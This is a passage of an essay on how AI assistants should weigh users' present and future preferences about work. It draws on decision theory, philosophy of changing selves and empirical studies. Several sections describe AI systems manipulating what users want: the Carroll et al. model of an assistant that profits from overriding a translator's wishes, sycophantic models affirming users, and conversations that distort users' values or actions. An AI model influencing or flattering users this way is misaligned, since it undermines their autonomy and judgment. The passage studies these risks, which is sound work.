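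|---|---|
| Only pay matters | 43% |
| Practising law is worth 15, and she can practise in either market | 21% |
| Practising law is worth 15, but she can practise only if the old market lasts | 35% |
| Only pay matters, and she can switch careers late and end up with 50 instead of 30 | 20% |
| Only pay matters, and a failed market leaves her with 10 instead of 30 | 56% |

The possibility of switching matters about as much as her love of law. So rather than refine its forecast, an assistant could do her more good by finding out whether a law degree would help her move into public health later. The averages also treat a guaranteed 60 as equal to an even chance of 20 or 100. A student with large debts and no family money may reasonably prefer the guaranteed 60, and she has to decide that for herself too.

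### When the value depends on a belief too

So far the 15 has stood for something the labour market can't affect. But suppose part of what she values is being needed, as when a client who would have gone to prison without her goes free. If an AI system could have argued the case just as well, she made less difference than she thought. If 9 of the 15 points came from making that difference and she lost all of them, *v* would fall to 6 and her threshold would rise from 21% to 34%.

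*Replaceable but Employed* (Gans, 2026) builds an economic model of this loss. In the model, workers value both producing something useful and the difference their own performance makes. When a machine can do the task, the work is just as useful but the worker makes less of a difference, even if nobody ever uses the machine.

Suppose a translator's version of a novel is worth 10 to its readers. Without her, the publisher would have hired a weaker translator whose version was worth 4, so she contributes 6. If a machine can then produce a version worth 9, her translation is still worth 10, but she contributes only 1.

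She can also lose her job because the work has come to mean less to her. Suppose she used to accept €40,000 a year because the work meant so much to her, and the machine costs €43,000 a year to license and check. The publisher keeps her. Once the work means less, she wants €45,000 to stay, and the publisher chooses the machine although it is no cheaper than before. If her contract instead fixes her pay at €42,000, she was earning €2,000 more than she needed to stay, and in Gans's model she absorbs a loss of up to that amount herself.

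The machine's developer can profit from this because it bases its fee on the cost of hiring a human. When human work loses meaning and costs more, the developer can charge more. Gans concludes that an invention can be profitable even when it lowers overall welfare, and that developers may have an extra reason to automate meaningful work that people have been willing to do for modest pay.

The evidence for the central assumption of Gans's model is thin. SmarterArticles describes a study of twenty European countries where robot use rose by 389% on average between 2005 and 2020, and the average worker's sense of meaning fell by 3.5% as a result. That loss is small, and it came from robots that were actually in use. The experiment by Nikolova and colleagues is closer to what Gans has in mind, because merely attributing creative work to AI lowered its meaning. Chess is evidence against his assumption.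 Computers have beaten the best players since the 1990s, but people still play because they enjoy the game and want to beat each other. The model should apply least to a translator who loves getting a sentence right, and most to one who wants to bring readers books they could not otherwise have.

### Is meaning worth having if it rests on a mistake?

Gans put more weight on publicity in an earlier abstract of the paper. He argued that a developer could do harm by publicly demonstrating a machine, because workers would see that it could replace them. According to SmarterArticles, he acknowledged that his measure of welfare counts the meaning people experience, including meaning that rests on beliefs a truthful demonstration might dispel. For example, if a translator feels needed because she wrongly thinks no machine could handle puns, her welfare falls in the model when she learns that one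 can.

Whether that is a real loss depends on the theory of wellbeing. If happiness is what matters, as Ng holds, she was better off before the demonstration. On an informed-preference theory, her wish to do the work because only she can do it never gave others much reason to satisfy it, since she would have dropped it if she had known the facts.

The current abstract no longer mentions demonstrations and attributes the loss to the machine's capability. That account fits a translator who wants to make a difference, not just to feel that she does. Her loss came when somebody built the machine, and not telling her about it would hide the loss without preventing it. It would also stop her from looking for work where she is still needed, perhaps in a language that machines handle badly.

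### Should an assistant say that it could do the translator's work?

The translator who asks an assistant to mark the errors in her draft already knows that it could have written a draft itself. Saying so would tell her nothing new, and she might well hear it as a sales pitch. She may have reason to be suspicious, because in Gans's model the company that sells the assistant may profit when people think less of human work. An assistant that regularly remarked on how quickly it could do its users' jobs would be advertising, even if every remark was true.

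Suppose a younger translator is about to turn down a salaried post and borrow money to set up on her own, and she tells an assistant that machines can't translate fiction well enough to worry publishers. Her plan depends on that belief, and an assistant that can produce a good draft of a novel has direct evidence against it. The assistant should tell her so before she signs the loan, whether or not she asks. If she is only translating a poem for her sister's wedding, the belief doesn't affect her plans, so the assistant has no reason to bring it up.

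If either woman asks whether the assistant could do her work, it should answer truthfully, which usually means saying which parts it can do and which it can't. It may be able to draft a chapter in a minute but not take responsibility for the book or persuade an editor to publish an unknown author. The younger translator could then test the assistant on a page she has already translated and compare the two versions.

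## How should present wishes be weighed against those a person will have later?

Even with good figures on her market, the translator may not know what to do. Suppose she is thinking of retraining as a speech therapist. The work doesn't attract her much now, but people tend to grow to like their jobs, and she expects that after a few years with patients she would be glad she had retrained. She also expects that she would be glad she had stayed if she kept drafting by hand.

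A translator deciding whether to become a therapist can't settle the choice by her later approval, because she will approve either way. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) finds two faults in the reasoning "I'll be glad I did it, so I'll do it". It ignores what the person wants now, and it makes the wrong comparison. Suppose that as a therapist she would rate therapy at 9 out of 10 and translation at 2, while as a translator she would rate translation at 7 and therapy at 3. She would be glad of her choice in both lives, but she is choosing between a life she would rate at 9 while living it and one she would rate at 7.

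Anyone who pushes her towards one of these lives faces the same problem. The philosopher L. A. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein worry about governments that nudge people into life-changing choices. They point out that people may approve of such a nudge afterwards only because it changed their values (reported in Pettigrew, 2022, *Nudging for changing selves*).

### Wishes a person has outgrown

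Derek Parfit recalls in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that between the ages of 7 and 24 he wanted most to be a poet. He then lost the desire, though he never decided that poetry mattered less. He asks whether having wanted this for so many years gives him a reason to write poems now, and thinks most people would find it hard to believe that it does.

Some past desires can easily be disregarded because they applied only if the person still had them. If I want to swim when the moon rises, I probably want to do it only if I still feel like it then. Other desires don't have this condition. Parfit imagines spending fifty years trying to save Venice, wanting it saved whether or not he goes on caring, and then losing interest. If all the desires of a lifetime counted equally, he might have to keep giving money to save Venice because of a wish he no longer has.

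Parfit uses these cases against the view that a rational person gives equal weight to everything she will ever want. Someone who ignores her past desires because they are past accepts that timing matters, so she needs another argument for giving future desires as much weight as present ones. One possible argument is that the translator's later self, unlike her younger self, will have to live with the choice.

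Parfit thinks ideals should be weighed differently from tastes. He borrows an example from Thomas Nagel, in which a young man who values risk and spontaneity expects to value security and status in twenty years. Parfit argues that the young man can't rationally give equal weight to ideals he now thinks worthless. If he believed his older self would be wiser, he would in effect have changed his mind already.

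This helps with the law student, who is twenty-four and may expect to care more about free evenings at forty. She can respect that change without thinking it an improvement, and it gives her a reason not to take a job that would fill all her evenings. But if she fears that a large firm would leave her caring only about money, she would regard the change as corruption. On Parfit's view, she needn't plan for that later self's comfort as if its values were as good as her present ones.

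### Choosing a life before knowing what it is like

Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for changing selves*, considers someone who will wish she were single if she marries and wish she were married if she doesn't. He answers that each life should be judged by how she would feel about it while leading it, not by how she would feel about it if she never led it. For the translator, this seems to favour retraining, since 9 is higher than 7 and her present lack of interest in therapy doesn't count. But Bykvist is asking only what is prudent, and the translator may care about more than her own good.

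Dale Dorsey argues that a fact can't count in favour of an act if it becomes a reason only when the person performs the act. In his example, an air force pilot named Faith has long wanted to be an astronaut. She can take the last set of tests, or a pill that will make her permanently prefer being a pilot. Dorsey thinks taking the pill would be imprudent, even though she would be just as well off. On his principle, the translator's future love of therapy is no reason to retrain, since she will have it only if she retrains.

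Heathwood (2024), in *From the Perspective of Prudence, Is It Just as Reasonable to Change…*, considers a version of the case in which thinking for a little longer, rather than taking a pill, would lead Faith to prefer staying a pilot. It seems wrong to call the extra thinking a mistake. Heathwood concludes that, as far as self-interest goes, changing one's desires to fit the world is just as reasonable as changing the world to fit one's desires. Dorsey's principle does look too strict, because it would rule out the usual reason for acquiring a taste, which is that you will enjoy the thing once you have learned to like it.

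Both sides assume that the translator can predict how she would feel. Paul doubts this in *Transformative Experience* (2014). She argues that some experiences teach people something they couldn't have learned otherwise and change what they care about. Her main example is having a child. People without children can read surveys of parents, but Paul thinks that choosing on other people's reports alone would leave them estranged from their own decision. She suggests they ask instead whether they want to discover what the new life would be like and who they would become.

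The translator can't fully know from her desk what it is like to help a stroke patient speak again, but she could learn a good deal by spending a week with a speech therapist. Paul's problem is worst for choices that nobody can try out, and many career changes can be tried out.

Agnes Callard describes a slower kind of change in *Aspiration* (2018). A student takes a music class because she wants to love classical music more than she does. She can't yet see the music's full value, so she goes to concerts partly for lesser reasons, such as getting a good grade. She knows these reasons are inadequate, and she looks to the person she is trying to become for a better understanding of that value. Callard thinks such a person acts rationally even though she can't yet properly explain why the music is worth it.

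A beginner may find drafting by hand tedious but do it because she hopes to develop an ear for sentences. An assistant that went only by what she enjoys now would offer to take over the drafting, and so remove the practice through which she hopes to change.

### The translator's calculation

Pettigrew gives a method for taking several selves into account. He treats a person as something like a company whose members are her past, present and future selves. The present self makes the decisions, as a chief executive does, on behalf of them all. For each option, she takes a weighted average of how much each self values the life it leads to:

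$$U = \alpha_1 U_1 + \alpha_2 U_2 + \dots + \alpha_n U_n$$

Each U is the value one self gives to that life, each α is the weight on that self, and the weights add up to 1.

In Pettigrew's example, Aneri must choose between joining the police and becoming a conservation officer. Conservation work is worth 5 to her now and later. Police work is worth 3 to her now, but training would make her value conformity more, and the job would then be worth 10 to her. If only her present and future selves count, she should join the police when her present self gets less than five-sevenths of the weight. Pettigrew cites research suggesting that police training does have this effect on recruits' values.

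The translator's choice has the same form. Continuing by hand is worth more to her now than it will be later, partly because she expects her rates to fall and partly because she expects her attachment to weaken. The numbers are invented:

| | Worth to her present self | Worth to the self who results |
|---|---|---|
| Continue by hand | 10 | 7 |
| Retrain | 4 | 9 |

If her present self has weight *a* and the later self has the rest, continuing wins when

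$$10a + 7(1-a) > 4a + 9(1-a)$$

This simplifies to 8*a* > 2, so continuing scores higher when *a* is above 0.25. With equal weights, continuing scores 8.5 and retraining scores 6.5. If her present self gets a tenth of the weight, retraining scores 8.5 and continuing scores 7.3.

Someone who acts only on her present wishes sets *a* at 1, while Bykvist's answer amounts to setting it at 0. Pettigrew allows almost any value in between. He thinks rationality puts very few limits on the weights, and that the limits he does find are closer to moral ones. In Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), he discusses his own long struggle over whether to adopt a child. He says he must give his future selves some weight because his decision affects them, but that this doesn't determine how much.

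### Why an assistant can't pick a neutral weight

Even with equal weights, the result depends on which selves the assistant counts. Suppose the translator has drafted for thirty years, has fifteen working years left after this one, and has always valued both options as she does now. Suppose also that the later figures apply from next year.

| Rule | Share of weight on selves who prefer drafting | Result |
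|---|---|---|
| One present self and one later self, equally | 50% | Continue |
| This year and each of the next fifteen, equally | 6% | Retrain |
| The past thirty years as well, equally | 67% | Continue |

An assistant could defend any of these rules as treating her selves equally.

Averaging the values of different selves also makes sense only if they are on the same scale, just as temperatures must all be in Celsius or all in Fahrenheit before they can be averaged. Economists can measure how strongly someone wants a thing by the risks she would take to get it, but this only puts her wishes at one time on a common scale. Comparing them with her later wishes requires a further assumption. If each point on the later self's scale is worth twice as much as a point on the present self's, the 7 and 9 become 14 and 18, and the threshold for *a* rises from 25% to 40%.

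An assistant that recommends retraining "for her long-term happiness" has therefore chosen how much weight to give her later self, whether or not its developers intended it to. Following her stated wish isn't neutral between her present and later selves either, because she may not have thought about the later one. But if she has, her wish already reflects the weight she chose to give her future.

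Franklin-Hall (2024), in *Remaining True to Ourselves*, asks whether those who decide for a person with dementia should follow the values she used to have or the ones she has now. The translator can make that choice herself. An assistant can show her how the result changes with the weight she gives to her present and later wishes, and ask how much present dislike she would accept for later enjoyment.

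### Has she changed her mind or had a bad week?

An assistant may also have to work out whether a new wish is a real change. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) tested how steady people's moral judgments are by asking participants which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Eight facts described each patient, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Participants completed up to five sessions over as much as two weeks. Each session had 60 choices, and six of the choices came up twice in every session. The results cover only the 404 of 1,410 participants who gave valid answers in at least three sessions.

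On average, people changed their answer to a repeated choice between 6% and 20% of the time. They were steadiest when seven of the eight facts favoured the same patient, and less steady when the facts were more evenly balanced. Keswani and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to each person's answers in each session. Some people relied on fewer facts as the sessions went on, while others kept changing how much weight they gave each fact. AI models trained on people's choices were least accurate for the least steady group. For one type of model, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for that group than for the steadiest one.

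Keswani and colleagues distinguish legitimate change, such as a judgment that develops with reflection, from noise, such as the effects of tiredness or wandering attention. They think AI systems should follow legitimate change and ignore noise, but that it is often impossible to tell which has occurred from people's choices alone. A participant who considers fewer facts by the fifth session may have worked out what matters, or may be tired of the survey. They recommend also asking people for their reasons.

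The study lasted days and used laypeople's answers to questions about kidneys, so it doesn't show how far career wishes drift over decades. It does suggest that one changed answer to a close question is weak evidence of a changed preference. Suppose the translator gives an uncharacteristic answer one time in five. If her lapses were independent, she would do so on two given days only one time in twenty-five. They probably aren't, since a bad month affects every day in it, but asking again later still helps.

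Pettigrew makes a similar distinction with two deathbed cases. Bill, a lifelong atheist, is terrified of dying and wants a priest. Pettigrew suspects that Bill's values haven't changed and that fear is stopping him from acting on them. Brenda, also an atheist, converts after visiting Michelangelo's *Pietà* in Rome day after day. When a car crash leaves her dying, she calls for a priest. Her values do seem to have changed. The translator's case is closer to Bill's if she asks about retraining on the night a client drops her, and closer to Brenda's if she asks after six months of volunteering at a stroke clinic, at least if the assistant didn't talk her into it.

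### Does a wish count for less because it will fade?

The translator has kept her preference while machine drafts became cheap and common, so it is doubtful that the preference will disappear as AI removes the conditions behind it. A critic of deference might predict that it will, and argue that it therefore deserves less weight now.

Even if the prediction is right, the critic risks counting her weakening attachment twice. The fall from 10 to 7 already allows for it, so an assistant that also marked down the 10 because the wish won't last would be penalising her again for the same change.

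What she is asking for also matters. If she wants the errors marked in this week's draft, her wish will last until the help is finished. Parents push a child on a swing even though he will soon outgrow it. Expecting a wish to end is a better reason for caution about commitments that would outlast it, such as a ten-year office lease, than about short-term help.

People want some things to happen even if they later stop wanting them. A translator may want to finish translating a novelist's complete works even if she is tired of him by the last volume. Parfit similarly wanted Venice to be saved whether or not he would still care about it later. Hardly anyone thinks a dying woman's wishes about her funeral count for less because she will soon have no wishes.

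Parfit thinks changed circumstances can undermine a commitment. He says it wasn't irrational in the nineteenth century to work for Esperanto as the world's common language, but it may be irrational now, given the position of English. This is probably because the cause now has little chance of succeeding. If the translator wanted to keep machine drafts out of publishing altogether, she should take the comparison seriously. If she wants to write her own sentences, she can still do that, though perhaps not for a living.

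### Staying loyal to what one has valued

The translator may say that she doesn't want to become someone who is happy without translation. Pettigrew takes this reluctance seriously. He describes a person who could campaign against oppression, with modest results, or learn to approve of it and be far more satisfied. If all her selves had equal weight and the gain in satisfaction were large enough, she ought to learn to approve, and he finds that conclusion intolerable. In milder cases, we say people have sold out when they swap their values for ones that are easier to satisfy.

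He therefore thinks it is often reasonable to give more weight to later selves whose values are close to one's present ones. This can change the translator's decision. If she gives her present self 20% of the weight in both options, retraining wins by 8.0 to 7.6. But the therapist she would become has less in common with her than the older translator does. If she raises her present self's share to 30% when she evaluates retraining, its score drops to 7.5 and continuing wins with 7.6.

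She may also feel that she owes something to her younger self, who perhaps turned down better-paid work to learn the craft. Pettigrew gives the example of a woman who goes to university partly because her late grandmother, who had made sacrifices for her education, wanted her to go. He thinks people may give weight to their past selves for the same reason. Economists would warn her that effort she can't recover is a sunk cost and shouldn't affect what she does next. Doody replies in *The Sunk Cost “Fallacy” Is Not a Fallacy* that people can reasonably carry on with a project because of what they have put into it, since it is reasonable to care what story others could tell about their lives.

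This is a good reason for the assistant not to treat her attachment as a mistake. But if she stopped caring about drafting altogether, as Parfit stopped caring about writing poems, her thirty years of doing it would give her at most a weak reason to continue. Loyalty is most persuasive while she still loves the work, when her present wish already supports staying.

Loyalty can also turn into an attempt to control one's later self. Parfit imagines a young Russian nobleman, a socialist, who has signed over the land he will inherit to the peasants. He fears he will become conservative, so he makes his wife promise never to let him cancel the gift, even if he begs. Years later he does beg, and Parfit thinks she should refuse. The translator might similarly tell her assistant never to draft for her, even if she asks. But the wife's promise protected the nobleman's ideals and the peasants' land,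 whereas the translator's instruction concerns only how she does her own work. If she asks for a draft a year later and explains that she has changed her mind, the assistant should write it. If she asks at midnight before a deadline, it could first remind her of the instruction and ask whether she wants to drop it or is just tired.

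## What if the assistant itself changes what people want from work?

Suppose the translator drops her instruction after a year and asks the assistant to write her first drafts. She may have changed her mind on her own, or working with the assistant may have changed it. If the assistant changed it, then by following her new wish it defers partly to its own influence.

### Why an assistant can't stay neutral

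What an assistant says about a wish can strengthen or weaken it. If it keeps telling the translator that her handmade drafts are the best part of her work, she will probably become more attached to them. If it asks every week whether the extra hours are worth it, she may start to doubt that they are. If it tries to take no side, she might hear that as approval. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) report in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that people often read "neutral" replies as affirming what the user had done.

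People also act on what assistants tell them. In an experiment described in *Tailored to you* (2026), people talked to an AI system for 20 minutes and later said they had followed its advice on matters such as careers and health. But in another experiment, few people adopted an AI system's moral advice when the system justified it badly.

The assistant can also change what people want by doing the work. If it writes the translator's drafts, she may become slower at drafting and enjoy it less, while getting better at revising and starting to enjoy that instead. Choosing can also change what people like. Kanwal and Tran review experiments in which people who had picked one of two things came to value it more and the other less, mostly when their first preference was weak or uncertain. The law student, who is still making up her mind, is probably more open to this change than the translator,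 who has been drafting for thirty years.

*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) warns that an AI acting for someone may pursue her stated goal while making her less able to revise it. If the student's assistant finds only corporate law courses and internships for her for two years, she will know little about criminal defence when she wonders whether she would prefer it.

Some preferences do seem stable. In *PRISM-X* (2026), researchers showed 530 people statements they had written roughly 22 months earlier about how an AI model should behave, and 92% agreed that the statements still represented their preferences. But people may have agreed in order to appear consistent, and the finding concerns chatbots, so it may not hold for preferences about careers.

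### A model in which the system can change the preferences

Engineers often describe an AI system's task as a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state, the system takes an action, the world moves to a new state, and a reward function scores the step. The reward function normally stays fixed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, let it depend on a second state, θ, which stands for whatever affects the person's evaluations, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's action can change both states:

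$$(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1}) \sim T(\cdot \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

Here *s* is the state of the world, *a* is the action, and *T* gives the probabilities of what comes next. The score for a step is R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}), so the same step can score well under one θ and badly under another. Anyone who wants the system to maximise its total score over *H* steps must first decide which θ does the scoring. Three natural choices are the person's initial preferences, her current ones at each step, and her final ones:

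$$U_{\text{initial}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_0} \qquad U_{\text{current}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t} \qquad U_{\text{final}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_H}$$

The choice matters a lot in the translator's case. Suppose the assistant can either mark her errors or write her drafts, and she scores a month of each as follows (the numbers are invented).

| Her preference | Assistant marks errors | Assistant writes drafts |
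|---|---|---|
| She loves drafting by hand | 6 | −8 |
| She would rather have finished drafts | 2 | 10 |

She starts the year loving drafting. Suppose also that one month of machine drafts is enough to change her preference, and that it never changes back. Over twelve months the totals are:

| Whose preferences do the scoring | Marks errors all year | Writes drafts all year |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | 72 | −96 |
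| Current | 72 | 102 |
| Final | 72 | 120 |

An assistant that maximises her current preferences, month by month, should override her in January. She hates the first month of drafting and scores it at −8, but she scores every later month at 10. Drafting overtakes marking in the fifth month, when its total reaches 32 points and marking's would have reached 30. Carroll and colleagues think recommender systems have a similar objective, since they treat each click as the score for the moment when the user makes it.

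A shorter horizon would protect the translator here, since over four months or fewer the assistant would do better to leave her alone. But short horizons encourage other kinds of influence. A system that optimizes only for the next click has an incentive to serve clickbait, because the later loss of trust doesn't count against it. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of horizon removes every incentive to influence people.

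Scoring by final preferences is worse. Drafting scores higher even over a single month, by 10 to 6, because the translator's preferences at the end of the month also determine the scores for the weeks she hated at the time. Carroll and colleagues compare this to reinforcement learning from human feedback, where raters judge an answer after reading it, so flattery can raise its rating. The comparison is loose because the translator isn't one of the raters.

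Following her initial preferences gives the answer she would want in January, but it also holds her to those preferences for the rest of the year. Suppose she injures her wrist in June and, without any prompting, comes to prefer machine drafts. The assistant would keep marking errors, and it would have no reason not to talk her back into drafting by hand if it could. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in.

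An assistant that serves someone's initial preferences can also make them miserable. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from Parfit in which Derek most wants to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. The assistant pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, because the young Derek would have rated every year of it highly.

### Is there a better objective?

These results don't show that all influence is bad. Suppose a pupil scores her first month of grammar drills at −8, then learns to like them and scores each later month at 10. Her scores match the translator's, but most people would call this good teaching. Carroll and colleagues likewise note that changing the story in their own examples, while keeping the mathematics the same, can make the influence look welcome. We therefore can't tell from the model which changes are legitimate.

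They compare eight objectives. One scores each step by the preferences the person would have had at that point without the system. This lets her preferences change over time, but it gives up on helping her develop in better ways than she would have without the system. Another forbids the system from changing how her preferences would have developed at all, which in most of their examples leaves it unable to do anything.

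Their most cautious proposal allows a policy only if every preference the person could come to have rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. If doing nothing scores zero, marking the translator's errors all year passes because the woman who loves drafting gives it 72 points and the woman who would rather have finished drafts gives it 24. Writing drafts all year fails because the woman who loves drafting gives it −96. Any mixture of up to five months of drafts with marking for the rest of the year also passes. The rule doesn't choose between these mixtures, and if the assistant could only write drafts, it would have to do nothing.

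All eight objectives either reward some undesirable influence or make the system too cautious to be much use. Better data wouldn't solve the problem, because Carroll and colleagues already assumed that the system knew everyone's preferences and how they would change. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another in ways they find acceptable without having a theory of changing selves.

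A later attempt to avoid lock-in has the assistant keep updating its picture of the user. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind model a user whose values follow a changing environment while her assistant pulls them back towards its record of what she used to value. If the environment changes at a constant rate, she ends up behind it by this many time steps:

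$$\text{lag} = \frac{\alpha + \lambda}{\lambda\, w}$$

where α is the strength of the assistant's pull, λ is how fast it updates its record, and *w* is how fast she learns from her surroundings. With their default settings of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.05, she is 40 steps behind. With no pull from the assistant she would be 20 behind, and if the assistant updated five times as fast she would be 24 behind. Faster updating helps, but in this model any pull leaves her worse off than none. She may not notice, because she uses the assistant for as long as it agrees with her, even if both are out of date.

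The model assumes that each environment has a best set of values and that people do better the closer they come to it. It does not show that the translator ought to keep up, because whether she should value whatever the new economy rewards is the point in dispute. Tomašev and colleagues say they draw no ethical conclusion and note that resisting social change can be a moral necessity. They also assume the strength of the assistant's influence instead of measuring it.

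### What happens in real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for harmful influence in 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors, Sharma and McCain, work at Anthropic, so the company was partly studying its own product. The researchers looked for three kinds of distortion, which Anthropic illustrates with someone deciding whether to quit her job:

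| Kind of distortion | In the job example | Severe potential |
|---|---|---|
| Reality | Claude gives her false ideas about her suitability for other roles | 1 in 1,300 conversations |
| Value judgment | She starts to put titles or pay above things she really values, such as creative fulfilment | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action | She sends a letter Claude drafted, which stresses qualifications she isn't sure of and leaves out her real motives | 1 in 6,000 |

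Mild cases of each kind were much more common, appearing in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale, so the rates are best treated as rough estimates.

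The rates measure potential for harm, because the researchers saw single conversations and could rarely tell what a user valued or did next. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this potential with a doctor, who controls a patient's treatment and much of what she knows about her illness. He could easily disempower her, but doesn't if he acts as she would want. Similarly, a law student who lets Claude plan her career may get the plan she would have made herself.

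The researchers also looked for signs that harm had happened, such as expressions of regret. They found signs of actual reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations and of actual action distortion in 0.018%. The true rates are probably higher, since someone who regrets taking a job has little reason to return to an old chat and say so.

Careers were the second most common subject of action distortion, after personal relationships. But fewer than 1% of conversations about education and careers had moderate or severe potential of any kind, compared with about 8% of those about relationships and lifestyle. People may hand over less of their judgment when asking about careers than about relationships.

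In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, those the researchers flagged as having moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Approval fell below average when users appeared to have acted on Claude's value judgments or scripts, often with regret. It stayed high among users who had adopted false beliefs, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false. Most users never rate anything, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a different answer.

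Training on such approval could make the problem worse. Sharma and colleagues tested one of the models Anthropic uses to score answers in training, with 360 invented prompts designed to invite disempowering replies. Picking the replies it scored highest didn't make disempowering ones much more or less common, so the scores neither reflected users' apparent liking for such replies nor corrected for it.

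Anthropic stresses that users mostly asked for what they got, with questions such as "what should I do?" This is a problem for a simple policy of deference, because an assistant that answers the manager's "tell me what to want from this job" follows his stated wish but also tells him what to wish for next.

### Does losing a skill matter?

If an assistant writes the translator's drafts, she may lose the ability to write them herself. Sharma and colleagues say that losing a skill doesn't necessarily disempower people. A sailor who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS still knows where she is and can go where she likes. In their view, the loss matters only if the person needed the skill to see the world accurately, judge what she values, or act on those values.

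Whether the translator is like the sailor depends on why she drafts. If she only wants good books to reach readers, she can lose the skill and still get what she wants. If she values making the sentences herself, using the skill is part of what she values, and a machine can't do that for her. She may also need the skill to judge the machine's work. If she learned to notice when a phrase sounds wrong through years of drafting, after a few years without practice she may approve drafts she would once have rejected.

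The test works less well if her values change along with her skill. She may lose the ability to draft and soon afterwards stop wanting to. Her actions would then fit her new values, and an observer who saw only her latest conversation would find nothing wrong.

### What agreement does to people

The study by Cheng and colleagues, published in *Science* in March 2026, gives better evidence of cause and effect because the researchers decided which replies each participant got. They first tested 11 AI models, which affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also tested the models on posts from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they behaved badly, using only cases where the community had said yes. The models sided with the poster in 51% of these cases.

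They then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two, people imagined themselves in a quarrel and read a reply that either affirmed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with an AI system over eight turns. People who got affirming replies were more convinced they were in the right, by 62% and 43% in the imagined quarrels and 25% in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologise or make amends, by 10% in the real quarrels and more in the imagined ones.

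In Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026), participants preferred the system that agreed with them, trusted it more, and were 13% more likely to say they would return to it. They rated agreeable and critical systems as equally objective. Telling participants that a reply came from an AI system made them trust it less, but it influenced them just as much.

Cheng and colleagues compared replies that agreed with people only with replies that disapproved. Without a neutral group, their results can't show how much of the difference came from flattery making people surer and how much from criticism making them less sure. Either way, the reply changed what people thought of their own conduct. The experiments measured intentions straight after one conversation, and they concerned quarrels rather than careers. The findings therefore extend more easily to a manager who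 asks whether he was right to go over a colleague's head than to one who asks whether he should want the promotion at all.

One conversation may also be a poor guide to the effects of months of use. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) points out that developers usually collect preferences from single interactions, when AI systems that seek a relationship with the user are most appealing. It also found that developers' choices about an AI system's personality, such as a warm or a professional tone, can lead users to see a tool as a friend and want more of its company.

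### Should developers govern how preferences develop?

Kanwal and Tran think developers should accept that assistants influence people and set limits on how. They call their proposal Constructive Alignment. It builds on the model by Carroll and colleagues, and adds the person's beliefs and the way the system presents information and options. The system should try to improve the person's life, but only in ways that satisfy five constraints, which they call meta-preferences:

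| Constraint | What it asks of the translator's assistant |
|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Don't set her immediate wants against her deeper commitments, for example by offering a quick draft whenever she is tired |
| Reflective endorsement | Act so that she won't look back and wish it had acted otherwise |
| Bounded influence | Don't change her preferences too much or too fast |
| Epistemic integrity | Don't make her factual beliefs about her market less accurate |
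| Empowerment under uncertainty | Keep her options open when it isn't clear what she wants |

The constraints partly make up for one another's faults. Reflective endorsement relies on the person's view at the end, so by itself it has the same weakness as scoring by final preferences: the assistant could satisfy it by changing her until she approved. Bounded influence is supposed to prevent that. It compares her preferences at each time with those she would have had under some baseline, and limits both the gap at any one time and the sum of the gaps:

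$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \Delta_\theta(t) \le B \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Delta_\theta(t) \le \delta_{\max}$$

Suppose her attachment to drafting would stay at 10 without the assistant, but falls to 9, 8, 7 and 6 over four quarters with it. The gaps are 1, 2, 3 and 4, which add up to 10. The assistant has behaved acceptably if the budget *B* is 12 and the largest permitted gap is 4, but not if the budget is 8.

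Kanwal and Tran propose this to avoid the excessive caution that Carroll and colleagues ran into. They argue that inaction always passes the cautious test, so in practice following the test would often mean doing nothing. A budget lets the assistant do useful things that change people a little. But somebody still has to choose the budget, and the mathematics doesn't determine what it should be.

The result also depends on which baseline someone chooses. The gaps add up to 10 if the baseline is a translator with no assistant. But if the baseline is a translator whose colleagues have all switched to machine drafts, her attachment might have fallen to 9, 8, 8 and 7 anyway, and the gaps would add up to only 2. The same assistant would then pass easily, even with a budget of 8.

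The main objection to the proposal is that it gives designers more control over what people want. They would choose the baseline and the limits, and they already decide how the assistant presents her options. To enforce the limits, they would also need a system that predicts how each way of presenting a choice will change what she wants. A company could use the same predictions to make her want more machine drafts.

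Kanwal and Tran can reply that designers already influence people, mostly without measuring it, and that explicit limits at least give outsiders something to criticise. Carroll and colleagues defend their own model in a similar way. They say that a company that wants to push users in some direction can simply reward its system for doing so, without a theory of changing preferences, and that avoiding unintended influence is harder.

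These replies work best for constraints that only restrict the assistant, and are weaker where Kanwal and Tran allow it to intervene. Kanwal and Tran say that limiting change is not enough when a person's existing preferences reflect structural harm such as discrimination, and that preserving her agency may then require intervention. The translator turned to drafting after her translation agency sent only men to conferences. A designer could classify her love of drafting as a product of discrimination and let the assistant gradually weaken it, although most of the philosophers who disagree about such histories would leave that judgment to her.

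Letting her set the limits would answer part of the objection. She could tell the assistant never to comment on how she works, or ask it to report every few months how much drafting she has handed over. But she would still be choosing from settings the company designed, and after a year with the assistant she might choose different ones.

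## May an assistant steer people away from what they say they want?

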